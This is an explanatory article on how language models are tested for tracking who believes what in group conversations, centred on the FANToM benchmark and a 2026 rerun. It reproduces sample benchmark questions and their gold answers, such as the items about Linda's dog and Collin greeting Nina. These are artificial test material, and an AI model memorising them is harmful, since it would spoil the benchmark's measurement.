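# Testing whether language models track who believes what in group conversations

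## Private belief, shared belief and common ground in a conversation

Belief tracking is the task of keeping an up-to-date record of what each participant in a conversation believes. To test a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) on this task, researchers give it a conversation in which some people missed a part. They then ask it what each person believes and what all of them take as agreed. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions, along with the answers that count as correct.

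Tracking who believes what is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to others, including states that differ from one's own. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in a 1978 paper about a chimpanzee, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025). Research on software for group conversations has mostly focused on other topics. *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (Sapkota, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 70 articles on conversations with more than two participants. It sorts research on participants' states of mind into emotion, engagement, personality and conversational intention, with no category for belief, and identifies theory of mind as a gap.

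### A meeting moves from two to three

Ana, Ben and Chloe share an office, and all three know that they have a budget meeting at two. Chloe steps out to take a call. While she is away, Ana says that the room is no longer free at two and suggests three, and Ben agrees. When Chloe comes back, they discuss the slides, and nobody mentions the time. Half an hour later, Ben runs into Chloe in the corridor and tells her that he and Ana have moved the meeting to three. Ana is at her desk and neither sees nor hears this, so she still plans to tell Chloe before lunch.

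| Moment | Ana believes | Ben believes | Chloe believes | Ana thinks Chloe believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | two | two | two | two |
| After Ana and Ben agree | three | three | two | two |
| After the corridor | three | three | three | two |

The call creates an information asymmetry, meaning that some participants have seen or heard things that others have not. A participant's belief is private if at least one other person in the conversation does not know that the participant holds it. When Chloe returns from her call, Ana's and Ben's belief in the new time is private because Chloe does not know they hold it.

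A shared belief is something every participant believes, whether or not they know that the others believe it. A belief can be both shared and private. After the corridor, "the meeting is at three" is a shared belief, but Chloe's belief in it is still private because Ana does not know that Chloe has it.

The last column of the table lists beliefs about beliefs. A belief's order is how deeply it is nested. "Chloe believes the meeting is at three" is first-order, and "Ana believes that Chloe believes the meeting is at two" is second-order. After the corridor conversation, both sentences are true, although Ana's belief about Chloe is false. Ben knows that Ana missed that conversation, so he has a third-order belief: he believes that Ana believes that Chloe believes the meeting is at two.

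Common ground is what participants believe, take one another to believe, and take one another to treat as accepted. The new time is not common ground. All three believe it, but Ana does not think Chloe does, so she will go out of her way to tell her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives a similar example, in which Betty emails Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men get the same information whether she emails them separately or together, but only a joint email makes it common ground between them.

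Let p be "the meeting is at three". E¹p means "everyone believes p", E²p means "everyone believes that everyone believes p", and each higher level adds another "everyone believes that" in front. On the strictest definition, p is common belief when Eⁿp holds for every n. After the corridor, E¹p holds but E²p fails because of Ana.

Now suppose Chloe passes Ana's desk and says, "I'll bring the printouts at three." She talks as though the new time were already settled between them, without announcing it. In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002) explains why such a remark can make the time common belief. If it is common belief between two people that one of them takes p to be common belief, and the other believes p, then p is common belief between them. Ana does believe that the new time is three, so Chloe's remark makes it common belief between them.

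Every pair now has the new time as common ground. Ana and Ben established it in the office, Ben and Chloe in the corridor, and Ana and Chloe through the remark about the printouts. The three as a group still do not have it as common ground, because Ben missed that remark and still believes that Ana believes that Chloe expects to meet at two. So E¹p and E²p hold, but E³p fails. A benchmark with only first- and second-order questions could not detect this failure, because at those depths everyone's beliefs about the time are the same as if Ana had announced the change to the whole office.

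A third person complicates a conversation largely by adding groups that can have their own common ground. Two people form only one group, while three people form three pairs and a trio, and five people form 26 groups of two or more. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on common ground uses an example from *Hamlet*, in which Gertrude has hidden Polonius behind a wall hanging while she talks to Hamlet. To follow the scene, spectators have to keep track of what each pair of characters shares, which they do without trouble.

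### One common ground, or one for each person

Theorists disagree about what common ground is a property of, and the choice of account affects what a benchmark can represent. On the group account, it is a property of several people together. Stalnaker starts from the endless series above and defines common belief as a property of the group that follows from its members' beliefs. He then loosens the definition, because people often go along with things they do not believe. Ben might doubt that the budget will ever pass and still plan the afternoon as if it will. In Stalnaker's final version, p is common ground if everyone accepts p for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts p, everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts p, and so on.

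An endless series is an awkward thing to put in anyone's head. By the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's count, three people who went only four levels deep would already need 120 separate propositions. The psychologist Herbert Clark (1996), in the chapter *Common Ground* of *Using Language*, calls the series impossible as a mental representation and prefers a definition that he takes from the philosopher David Lewis. It relies on a shared basis, some event or situation b that meets these conditions:

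1. Everyone in the group has information that b holds.
2. b indicates to everyone that everyone has that information.
3. b indicates to everyone that p.

The definition is finite, and it explains the office case without requiring us to count levels. The conversation in the office is a basis for Ana and Ben, the one in the corridor is a basis for Ben and Chloe, and the remark about the printouts is a basis for Ana and Chloe. No single event is a basis for all three people, but one email to all of them would have been.

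Lewis is usually cited alongside Stalnaker as a source of the group account, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lewis defined a structure of shared *reasons* to believe, and people can have a reason to believe something without believing it. Suppose Chloe had stayed in the room for the change of time but had been reading her phone. She would have had every reason to believe the meeting was at three, but she would have turned up at two. Benchmarks that infer belief from presence would wrongly count her as believing it was at three.

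On the individual account, which is widespread in cognitive science, common ground is each person's own estimate of what is mutual. Clark argues that only an omniscient being could state that something is common ground for two people. The people themselves can act only on their individual beliefs about it. He imagines looking at a shell on the beach with his son. Clark thinks they mutually believe it is a snail shell, while his son thinks they mutually believe it is a conch. Neither notices the mismatch until Clark mentions "the snail shell" and his son asks what snail shell he means.

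Only the individual account lets two people's common grounds differ. When Chloe returns from her call, the group account gives the three colleagues one common ground, which contains no meeting time because Ana and Ben no longer believe in two o'clock and Chloe has not heard of three. That is correct, but it omits that Chloe thinks two o'clock is still agreed. The individual account records this mismatch, since Chloe's common ground contains "two" and Ana's does not. *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual account in Common-ToM, a benchmark drawn from telephone calls between two speakers, because, it argues, the group account cannot represent false belief about what is mutual. *Finding Common Ground* (Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues, 2023), which annotated those calls, also kept a separate common ground for each speaker.

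The accounts differ less than this suggests, because Stalnaker also allows for Chloe's mistake. He uses "presuppositions" for what a speaker believes to be common belief, and he allows two people's presuppositions to differ, provided that at least one person in the group has a false belief. So what the cognitive scientists call "common ground" is, to a fair extent, what he calls "presupposition".

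Stalnaker and Clark disagree about whether a belief can become common by accident. In Stalnaker's logic, if each person believes that p is common belief, then it is. Clark describes a father and son who each leave the other a note saying that the father will be home at six. Neither reads the other's note, but each assumes the other has read his. By Stalnaker's rule, it is then common belief that the father will be home at six. Clark objects that neither is justified in assuming this is common belief, because they have no shared basis for it.

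Some evidence suggests that people keep a separate record for each conversation partner. In *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions*, Horton and Brennan (2016) describe an unpublished experiment in which pairs of people matched cards showing abstract figures over several rounds. One pair called a figure "the bell bottomed jumper", while a pair next door called it "the anchor". When the experimenters swapped partners, a woman from the first pair dropped the short name and went back to a hedged description, saying the figure looked like "maybe a person jumping in the air". Reunited with her old partner, she immediately returned to the guy with the bell bottoms. Horton and Brennan suspect that fairly simple memories tied to a partner can produce this behavior without elaborate reasoning about minds. Likewise, a correct answer from a language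 model does not show how the model reached it.

### From puppets to transcripts

These benchmarks descend from the false-belief test for children. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, based the Sally-Anne version on an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Children do not pass reliably until after the age of four, though Horton and Brennan note that three-year-olds do better when the experimenter has them act out what happens next, so the form of the question affects the result. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, adapted the test into short written stories, and every model they tried failed. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation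 of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, showed that a program could solve the existing tasks without any theory of mind, by exploiting regularities in the data. Their replacement, ToMi, has equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories, but Soubki and colleagues report that later work found the same kind of weakness in it.

In a Sally-Anne story, the narrator states every move and who was in the room. In dialogue, beliefs change because somebody speaks, and the reader has to work out who heard, whether they understood and whether they agreed. When Ana suggests three o'clock, nothing is settled until Ben answers. Soubki and colleagues identify open questions and repairs of misunderstandings as moments when common ground is mismatched even though nobody has left the room. FANToM, a benchmark of generated conversations, is closer to the Sally-Anne story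 because its characters leave and rejoin the conversation.

A test based on dialogue can have the model either read the conversation or take part in it. Most of the benchmarks in Sarıtaş and colleagues' table do not have the model interact with anyone. A model that only reads is usually an omniscient observer, which means it reads the whole conversation, including parts that some participants missed. In the office case, its typical mistake would be to say, right after the call, that Chloe expects to meet at three, because "three" is in the transcript. This observer is still less omniscient than Clark's imaginary being, because it has access to what everyone says but not to what they think.

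### Where the correct answers come from

A gold label is the answer that a benchmark counts as correct. ToMi's labels take almost no extra work to produce because the program that writes each story records all the characters' beliefs as it goes, as the supplement by Le and colleagues explains. The characters have no beliefs beyond that record, so the labels cannot be wrong about them.

Conversations need a different approach, such as an access rule, which assumes for labelling that participants know exactly what was said while they were present. In the office example, the rule labels Chloe's belief "two" after her call and "three" after the corridor conversation. If the transcript omits that conversation, her gold label stays at "two" even though she expects three. The rule would also label her belief "three" if she had stayed in the room reading her phone, even though she might have missed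 what was said.

The other option is to have human annotators read the transcript and judge what each speaker believed at each point. They sometimes read ahead to do this. In the telephone calls, Markowska and colleagues had to look at a person's reply to learn what that person had believed when asked the question. Annotators will differ in these judgements, so researchers have several of them label the same material and measure how far they agree.

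Cohen's kappa is the usual measure for two annotators. It corrects their raw agreement for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Suppose two annotators sort 100 statements into "common ground" and "not common ground", and each picks "common ground" 90 times. They agree on 85 statements as common ground and 5 as not, so their observed agreement is 90%. Two people who each picked "common ground" at random 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of statements. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each annotator had used the two labels equally often and they had still agreed on 90 statements, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

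Most of what people say to each other enters the common ground without dispute. Soubki and colleagues found so many statements of this kind in the telephone calls that they kept only a tenth of them for their benchmark. Markowska and colleagues had four annotators label the same calls, and the average kappas between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.58 to 0.87. A kappa above 0.6 is usually read as substantial agreement, and one above 0.8 as almost perfect.

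Kappa measures only whether annotators agree. Two annotators who follow the access rule will give Chloe the same label every time, even when she was in the room but not listening.

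## FANToM: who knows what when people leave and rejoin a conversation

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) applies the access rule to conversations that a language model wrote. It has roughly 10,000 questions about 256 small-talk conversations in which characters leave, miss something and come back. It uses conversations because written stories tend to reveal the answer. A narrator may mention, for instance, that Carlos did not see the apple move, whereas people talking to each other rarely give such hints.

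Generated dialogue also avoids the problem of Chloe and her phone. The characters do nothing outside the transcript, so none of them can be in the room without listening unless the transcript shows it.

### Writing the conversations and the answers

Kim and colleagues had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, write the dialogue one stretch at a time. The first prompt named a topic, such as pets, and two or three characters who had just met at a social event. After each stretch, the program picked somebody at random to leave or join, and the talk moved to a new subtopic. Up to five characters could be in the conversation at once. Anyone leaving got one of 64 stock excuses, such as a coffee break or an expiring parking meter, and had to announce the departure. When somebody came back, the researchers prompted InstructGPT not to mention details of the earlier conversation.

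Kim and colleagues consider it a limitation that all their characters are strangers, since friends and co-workers reason about each other differently. But using strangers also helps keep the belief labels correct. If Kailey were an old friend of Linda's, she might know all about Linda's dog before the conversation started, so we couldn't infer her beliefs from the part she missed.

GPT-4 then read the conversation, with a line marking where the absent character returned, and listed what the others had said before that line but had not repeated after it. From this list it wrote three factual questions, each with a full answer and a limited answer. It wrote the full answer from the stretch that the character had missed, and the limited answer from only the stretch in which the character took part.

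In the paper's main example, Kailey goes for coffee while Linda tells David and Sally about her new dog. The factual question is "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" The full answer is that Linda has a golden retriever, and the limited answer is that there is no information on the breed.

So GPT-4 never had to work out what Kailey knows, because the program cut the conversation in the right place and gave GPT-4 the pieces. The version that extracted the missing information, gpt-4-0314, later took the test itself and got fewer than 1% of the question sets entirely right, because this time it had to separate the two stretches on its own.

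*Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which added further labels to FANToM, applies the access rule to every utterance between a character's arrival and departure. It also notes that in some FANToM conversations the others bring the returning character up to date. That character then ends up with a true belief, which the label has to reflect.

The rule determines what a character heard, but not what the character believes as a result, and the limited answers sometimes attribute beliefs that the conversation only weakly supports. In one conversation, while Gina is away, Anna says that she got through some punishing workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. After Gina returns, Anna says that upbeat music gets her in the zone. The belief question is how Gina thinks Anna motivated herself through difficult workouts, and the gold label is that Gina believes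 Anna listened to upbeat, energetic songs. Gina might well guess that, but she might also have no view, because nobody has told her how Anna got through those workouts.

To check the dataset, Kim and colleagues hired 32 crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, and three of them read each conversation. Ten conversations received at least one vote for incoherence, though never a majority, and the researchers revised all ten. Workers also verified the answers to the two-choice belief questions, and the researchers removed every question set that a worker marked as wrong, about 8.6% of the sets. Some doubtful labels remained. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a 2026 rerun, disputes one of them.

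### Six questions about one dog

Each factual question yields six types of question about the characters. For Linda's dog they are:

| Type | Question to the model | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free-form | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Kailey does not know the breed |
| Belief, two-choice | The same question, with two options: Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever, or Kailey does not know the breed | The second option |
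| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability, yes/no | Does David know the correct answer? (repeated for each character) | Yes for Linda, David and Sally; no for Kailey |
| Information access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access, yes/no | Does Sally know this? (repeated for each character) | Yes for Linda, David and Sally; no for Kailey |

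For the answerability questions, the model has to find the breed in the conversation and then work out who heard it. The information access questions supply the breed, so the model only has to work out who heard it.

Being present at the end of a conversation is neither necessary nor sufficient for being on the list of people who know something. In another FANToM conversation, Hazel tells Zachary and Cory about her index funds and then leaves to look after her pet. Alec joins after she has gone. The correct list of people who know how Hazel invests is Hazel, Zachary and Cory, which includes Hazel even though she has left and omits Alec even though he is present.

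Some belief questions are second-order, such as what David thinks Kailey believes about the breed. The benchmark has 703 factual questions and 1,415 belief questions in each of the two formats, or about two per fact. Each yes/no question covers one character, so there are 2,689 of each kind, nearly four per fact.

### Two requirements from psychology

FANToM's design follows two criteria from *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (Quesque and Rossetti, 2020), a review of the classic tests. The review found that most of those tests can be passed without representing another person's mental state, and some without representing any mental state at all.

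The first criterion, non-merging, requires a test to make respondents distinguish another person's mental state from their own. If you and a friend both think the TV remote is on the sofa, and someone asks where your friend thinks it is, you may answer "on the sofa" by reporting your own belief. In FANToM, the model has read the whole conversation, including the part about the golden retriever, while Kailey has heard nothing about the dog, so its knowledge differs from hers. But David knows exactly what the model has read, so a model that assumes everyone knows everything could also correctly answer "yes" about him.

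The second criterion is mentalizing, which means that a simpler process should not be enough to pass. Somebody who sees laughter and reports joy may just have recognized a facial expression. For a language model, the obvious simpler process is matching words. Kim and colleagues therefore made sure that the wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the right ones do. The wrong answer "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever" repeats what Linda said, while the right answer "Kailey does not know the breed" repeats almost nothing. A model that copies the most relevant sentence will get the factual question right and the belief question wrong.

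Several models did something like this. The March version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0314, had the best score on the factual questions, 77.6 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, but it answered only 29.3% of the free-form belief questions correctly. The June version scored 62.9 on the factual questions and answered 65.3% of the belief questions correctly.

The precaution creates an opposite shortcut. If the questions are about something a character missed, a model could do well on the belief questions by always answering that the character doesn't know about it. Kim and colleagues' code therefore includes a control task with conversations where nobody misses anything. A model that always gives that answer should fail the control task.

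### Scoring the answers

A free-form answer could be worded in any number of ways, so Kim and colleagues scored it by distance. A program called SentenceBERT converts a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The model's answer counts as correct if it is closer to "Kailey does not know the breed" than to "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever". Kim and colleagues noticed that nonsense, such as a character's name repeated over and over, can therefore count as correct.

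As a safeguard they also report token F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The answer "Kailey does not know what breed Linda has" shares five words with the six-word reference, so its word-overlap score is 10/14, or 0.71. "Kailey does know the breed" means the opposite of the reference but scores 10/11, or 0.91. Word overlap therefore cannot replace the distance test, so Kim and colleagues compute it only for answers that pass that test. A good model has to do well on both.

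The safeguard was needed because Falcon Instruct 40B, an open model smaller than GPT-4, would have ranked first on the distance test alone. When prompted to reason step by step, Falcon passed that test 72.1% of the time, while GPT-4's best result was 66.7%. But Falcon's token F1 was 18.4, against 44.0 for GPT-4.

The other formats are simpler to score. In the two-choice question, the model must pick the option that fits what Kailey heard. A list must name everyone who knows and nobody else, with no partial credit, so "Linda, David, Sally, Kailey" and "Kailey" both score zero. For the yes/no questions, a program searches the response for phrases such as "yes" or "does not know".

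The main measure is the all-correct score, the share of question sets in which a model correctly answers every question about the same piece of information. Kim and colleagues report one version that covers all six question types and another that leaves out the free-form belief questions. They use the five-type version to compare models with people, and the figures below use it unless otherwise noted.

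### The 2023 results

Kim and colleagues tested thirteen models with and without chain of thought, which here meant adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt. They also fine-tuned (further trained) Flan-T5 XL, a fairly small Google model, on FANToM questions about some topics and tested it on questions about others. For a human baseline, eleven graduate students in computer science worked through 32 question sets, with the same instructions as the models and no examples.

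| | All-correct | Belief, two-choice | Answerability, list | Information access, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.5 | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned | 53.7 | 93.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought, June | 26.6 | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought, October | 14.8 | 74.7 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4, June | 12.3 | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 |
| InstructGPT | 0.4 | 17.7 | 56.3 | 33.8 |

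These percentages are out of date, as the 2026 rerun put several newer models above 60% on the all-correct score. Including the free-form questions lowered the score of GPT-4 with chain of thought to 18.4% in June and 6.8% in October, and that of the fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL to 26.5%. There is no human score for all six question types because the students were not given the free-form questions.

The students did not get the yes/no questions either. Kim and colleagues considered them redundant for anyone who had just written the lists. They are probably right, since a student who writes "Linda, David, Sally" is unlikely to then deny that David knows. But omitting the questions assumes that people have the consistency that the score is meant to test in models. The human score therefore covers three question types, while the models' scores cover five, two of which are repeated for every character.

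The sample is also small. The 87.5% is 28 sets out of 32, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 95%. Even the lower bound is far above GPT-4's score.

The two GPT-4 runs with chain of thought used the same version name, gpt-4-0613, but the score almost halved between June and October. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn that models available only through a company's servers can change without notice, and recommend testing open models, which stay fixed. Their main worry is that companies will train on published test questions and push scores up. Here the score went down, which makes it just as hard to say what "GPT-4" could do in 2023.

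All the scores in the table come from short inputs, which contain only the part of the conversation around one character's absence and return and average 13.8 turns. Full conversations average 24.5 turns. On full conversations, GPT-4 with chain of thought scored 15.4% in June, compared with 26.6% on short inputs, and the fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL scored 47.1%, compared with 53.7%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having to find the relevant passage before it can reason about who heard it.

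### Too many names on the list

When models made mistakes in listing who knew a piece of information, they more often included someone who didn't know it than left out someone who did. This mistake is typical of an observer who has seen the whole conversation and assumes the characters know everything in it.

Chain of thought reduced these errors, but it made most models more likely to leave out people who did know. On yes/no questions, too, its reliable benefit was fewer false "yes" answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps models identify who is unaware. It may instead have made them more reluctant to credit anyone with knowledge, which would also remove wrong names from the lists, along with some right ones.

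More strangely, models did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones. In October, GPT-4 without chain of thought got 49.1% of first-order and 63.0% of second-order belief questions right. Second-order scores were higher in twelve of the fourteen model and prompt combinations that Kim and colleagues list. The exceptions are InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both with chain of thought. Le and colleagues had seen the same pattern on ToMi, but Hu and colleagues cite another benchmark on which performance fell as beliefs were nested more deeply.

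The second-order scores don't show that models find nested beliefs easy. David was there when Kailey left, so he correctly thinks she does not know the breed, and a model can ignore David and still be right. In the office case, by contrast, Ana mistakenly believes that Chloe expects to meet at two, so a model that ignored Ana would give the wrong answer, "three". The second-order scores also match the free-form results, so they depend on the same distance measure that put Falcon ahead of GPT-4.

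Kim and colleagues split the second-order questions further. Some loop back to the person who holds the belief, such as what Linda thinks Kailey believes about Linda's dog. Others involve a third person, such as what David thinks Kailey believes about it. Most models did a little better on the looping questions, which involve fewer characters, but for GPT-4 without chain of thought the difference was under one percentage point. With chain of thought, GPT-4 scored about three points higher on the looping questions in June and about three points lower in October.

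### Illusory theory of mind, or harder formats

Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind illusory when it answers some questions correctly but fails others that require the same reasoning. They argue that all six question types depend on who is aware of the information, so a model that kept track of this could answer all of them. In June, GPT-4 with chain of thought chose the right belief for 80.6% of questions but produced the right answerability list for only 51.1%. They reason that the model must have reached some of the correct beliefs without tracking who has the information, even though working out what Kailey believes requires it. Kim (2023), in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, writes that the capacity "has not yet emerged in any manner".

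Answers to the list questions are weaker evidence about belief tracking than they look. To answer what Kailey believes, a model has to determine whether Kailey heard about the dog, but to write the list, it has to determine this for all four characters. Guessing at random also gets the two-choice question right half the time, while four names can form sixteen different lists, counting the empty one. Even a model that tracked everyone fairly well, with occasional mistakes, would therefore show some gap between the two formats.

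Hu and colleagues describe failures of this kind as "wrong for the wrong reasons". In their example, Sam sees a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Models that correctly said Sam would expect chocolate still said so after researchers made the bag transparent. The models may have failed because they had no theory of mind, as many people concluded, or because they did not connect "transparent" with being able to see inside. People also do worse on these altered versions, though still much better than the models.

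Experiments by Hu and Frank (2024) support the idea that format matters more to weaker models. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, they gave open models the same problems in a more and a less demanding form. In one comparison, the demanding form required a model to produce the answer to a number pattern or a trick arithmetic question, while the easier form only tested whether it assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones. Scores were lower in the demanding form, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. None of the problems involved anybody's beliefs, so the work shows only that a format gap like FANToM's can arise without any difference in the underlying ability.

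The best defense of Kim and colleagues is that the students scored almost the same in every format, between 90.6% and 93.8%. If the lists were much harder, the students should have struggled with them too. It is unclear how far this applies to models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) makes the general point that a task that is trivial for a person may not be trivial for a language model. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models* objects to assuming that a model that reasons one way about a situation will do so on every question about it, since this holds much better for people than for current models.

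Even people's scores can be inconsistent across tests that differ enough. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* reports an average correlation of 0.089, across 27 samples, between two popular tests, one that uses short stories and one that asks people to read expressions from the eyes. The paper treats this low correlation as a reason to doubt the tests. Consistent answers are more reasonable to expect on FANToM, because its six questions are all about who knows one fact.

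InstructGPT's scores are hard to explain by difficulty alone. It wrote the correct answerability list 56.3% of the time, more often than GPT-4 with chain of thought, but chose the right belief only 17.7% of the time, even though choosing a belief is supposedly the easier format. Guessing would give 50%, so InstructGPT must have favored the option that mentions the golden retriever. It may have failed to separate Kailey's view from the transcript, but it could equally be that InstructGPT often had the right information about who knew and the option's tempting wording overrode it.

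The control task separates the two readings somewhat better. Nobody in the control conversations misses anything, so if a model still gives inconsistent answers, the cause must be something other than overlooking an absence. Hu and colleagues recommend control conditions for this purpose, and Kim and colleagues published control results for 2024 models.

| Both formats correct (%) | Somebody missed the information | Nobody missed anything |
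|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), answerability | 21.5 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), information access | 6.4 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, answerability | 7.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, information access | 0.8 | 61.1 |

GPT-4 Turbo did about equally badly on the answerability questions whether or not anyone had left the conversation, so its inconsistency on them is not evidence that it loses track of absent people. It most likely has trouble with the question itself, which requires it to find an answer and then judge who could give it.

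On information access, the same model fell from 76.9% to 6.4% once somebody had missed the information. A model that assumes everyone knows everything would do well on the control and fail the main task, so part of the fall may come from a habit of naming everyone, though a model with that habit is still not tracking who was in the room. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, did far worse on both kinds of question when somebody had been absent, so the format explanation accounts for less of its failure than of GPT-4 Turbo's.

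## FANToM run again on the models of 2026

GPT-4's scores from 2023 are a poor guide to current models, so Lukas Frei ran FANToM again in 2026 and posted the results on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI and reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached an all-correct score of 67.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4 Pro also passed 60%. Frei concludes that models have improved a great deal since 2023 but still do worse than people. The improvement is well supported, though smaller than Frei suggests. The comparison with people is less certain because it depends on the small human baseline from 2023.

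### A smaller sample and a new grader

Frei used 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets to save time and money. The sample was stratified to keep the benchmark's proportions of longer and shorter conversations, simpler and more complex beliefs, and information that somebody missed and that everybody heard.

The last of these proportions matters because counting sets in which nobody missed anything would make the 2026 models look better than those of 2023. Frei's score appears to leave those sets out. No whole number of sets out of 174 gives 67.4% (117 would be 67.2% and 118 would be 67.8%), but 95 out of 141 does. About 141 sets in the sample should involve missed information, given that FANToM has 703 factual questions of that kind. This isn't proof, because 116 out of 172 also gives 67.4%.

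Frei also replaced the original grading programs with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. The phrase search that Kim and colleagues used for the yes/no questions counted "knows" as a yes and "no" as a no, so the answer "No, only Linda knows" matched both. A program that searches for names could likewise misgrade the correct answer "Linda, David and Sally, but not Kailey" because it includes Kailey's name. A language model should grade both answers correctly.

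The new grader is probably more accurate, but it makes the results harder to compare with those from 2023. The old programs searched for phrases, a method most likely to make mistakes on long answers. Chain of thought produces long answers, so GPT-4's scores with it may have been too low. Grading one batch of answers with both methods would show how much of the improvement came from the new grader.

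### Which GPT-4 score to compare with

Frei gives 12.3% as the best all-correct score of 2023. The original results of Kim and colleagues include several higher ones. The 12.3% belongs to GPT-4's June run on short inputs, without chain of thought and without the free-form questions. Changing any of these settings changes the score:

| GPT-4, June 2023, all-correct score (%) | Without free-form questions | With free-form questions |
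|---|---|---|
| Short input | 12.3 | 8.2 |
| Short input, chain of thought | 26.6 | 18.4 |
| Full conversation | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Full conversation, chain of thought | 15.4 | 10.1 |

Frontier models in 2026 usually reason before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. If the models Frei tested did, 26.6% is the fairer baseline, and the best score has risen about two and a half times rather than more than five times.

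The fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL scored even higher in 2023, but it had been trained on FANToM questions, so comparing it with GPT-5.5 is not quite fair. The newer models may also have seen the benchmark in training, since it has been public since 2023. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), who tested twelve models on FANToM and eight other public benchmarks in *Jev-ToM*, say they cannot rule this out.

### Wrong names and missing names

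As in 2023, the models did much better on two-choice belief questions than on questions that asked for a list of names, partly because a list requires a judgement about every person. The students scored about the same across formats, which Frei takes as a sign that people build a single stable picture of the conversation and answer every question from it.

Frei traced the models' failures to two kinds of mistake. One was ignoring who had been absent. In a conversation that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong, Josue talks about how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities. Nathaniel arrives afterwards and describes a life-changing experience of his own. Claude answered as if Nathaniel had heard Josue's story, apparently because Josue had told it to the group.

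*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mistake in a different set of models. When a latecomer heard only the end of a discussion, the models sometimes assumed that person knew all of it. They were also misled when people went on talking about a related subject after the latecomer arrived. This may have happened with Nathaniel, since his own story continues Josue's theme.

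The other mistake was requiring explicit confirmation before crediting someone with knowledge. In one conversation, Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are discussing support networks when Tatianna joins and tells them how she has used her difficulties to help others. Jada replies that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. Cash hears this, but GPT-5.5 would not credit him with the belief because nobody had stated it outright. Frei considers this too cautious and says such caution made the models leave people off their lists fairly persistently.

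The caution Frei describes looks like the side effect chain of thought had in 2023, when it kept wrong names off the lists but made most models leave out some right ones. Prompting the models to be stricter about who knows what might therefore help with Nathaniel but make things worse for Cash.

Claude's mistake is the more serious one, because Nathaniel had no way of knowing about Ecuador. GPT-5.5's answer about Cash was wrong under the access rule. But a model that requires some sign that Cash took in the remark, or agreed with it, is applying a stricter standard, which would sometimes be better in a real conversation, as in the case of Chloe and her phone.

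### Collin greets Nina as Elena

One item Frei examined has a gold label that is hard to defend. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there, and then Elena leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is what Collin believes about Nina's knowledge of the tradition.

According to the gold label, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about it, because she wasn't there when he described it. The model answered that Collin believes she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

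Each step of the model's reasoning is sound. Collin mistakes Nina for Elena. He remembers telling Elena about the tradition, so he thinks the woman in front of him knows about it. But if somebody asked him whether Nina knew about it, he would probably say no, because as far as he is aware, Nina hasn't been in the conversation. Both answers are right, depending on whether "Nina" means the woman he is looking at or the person he would call Nina.

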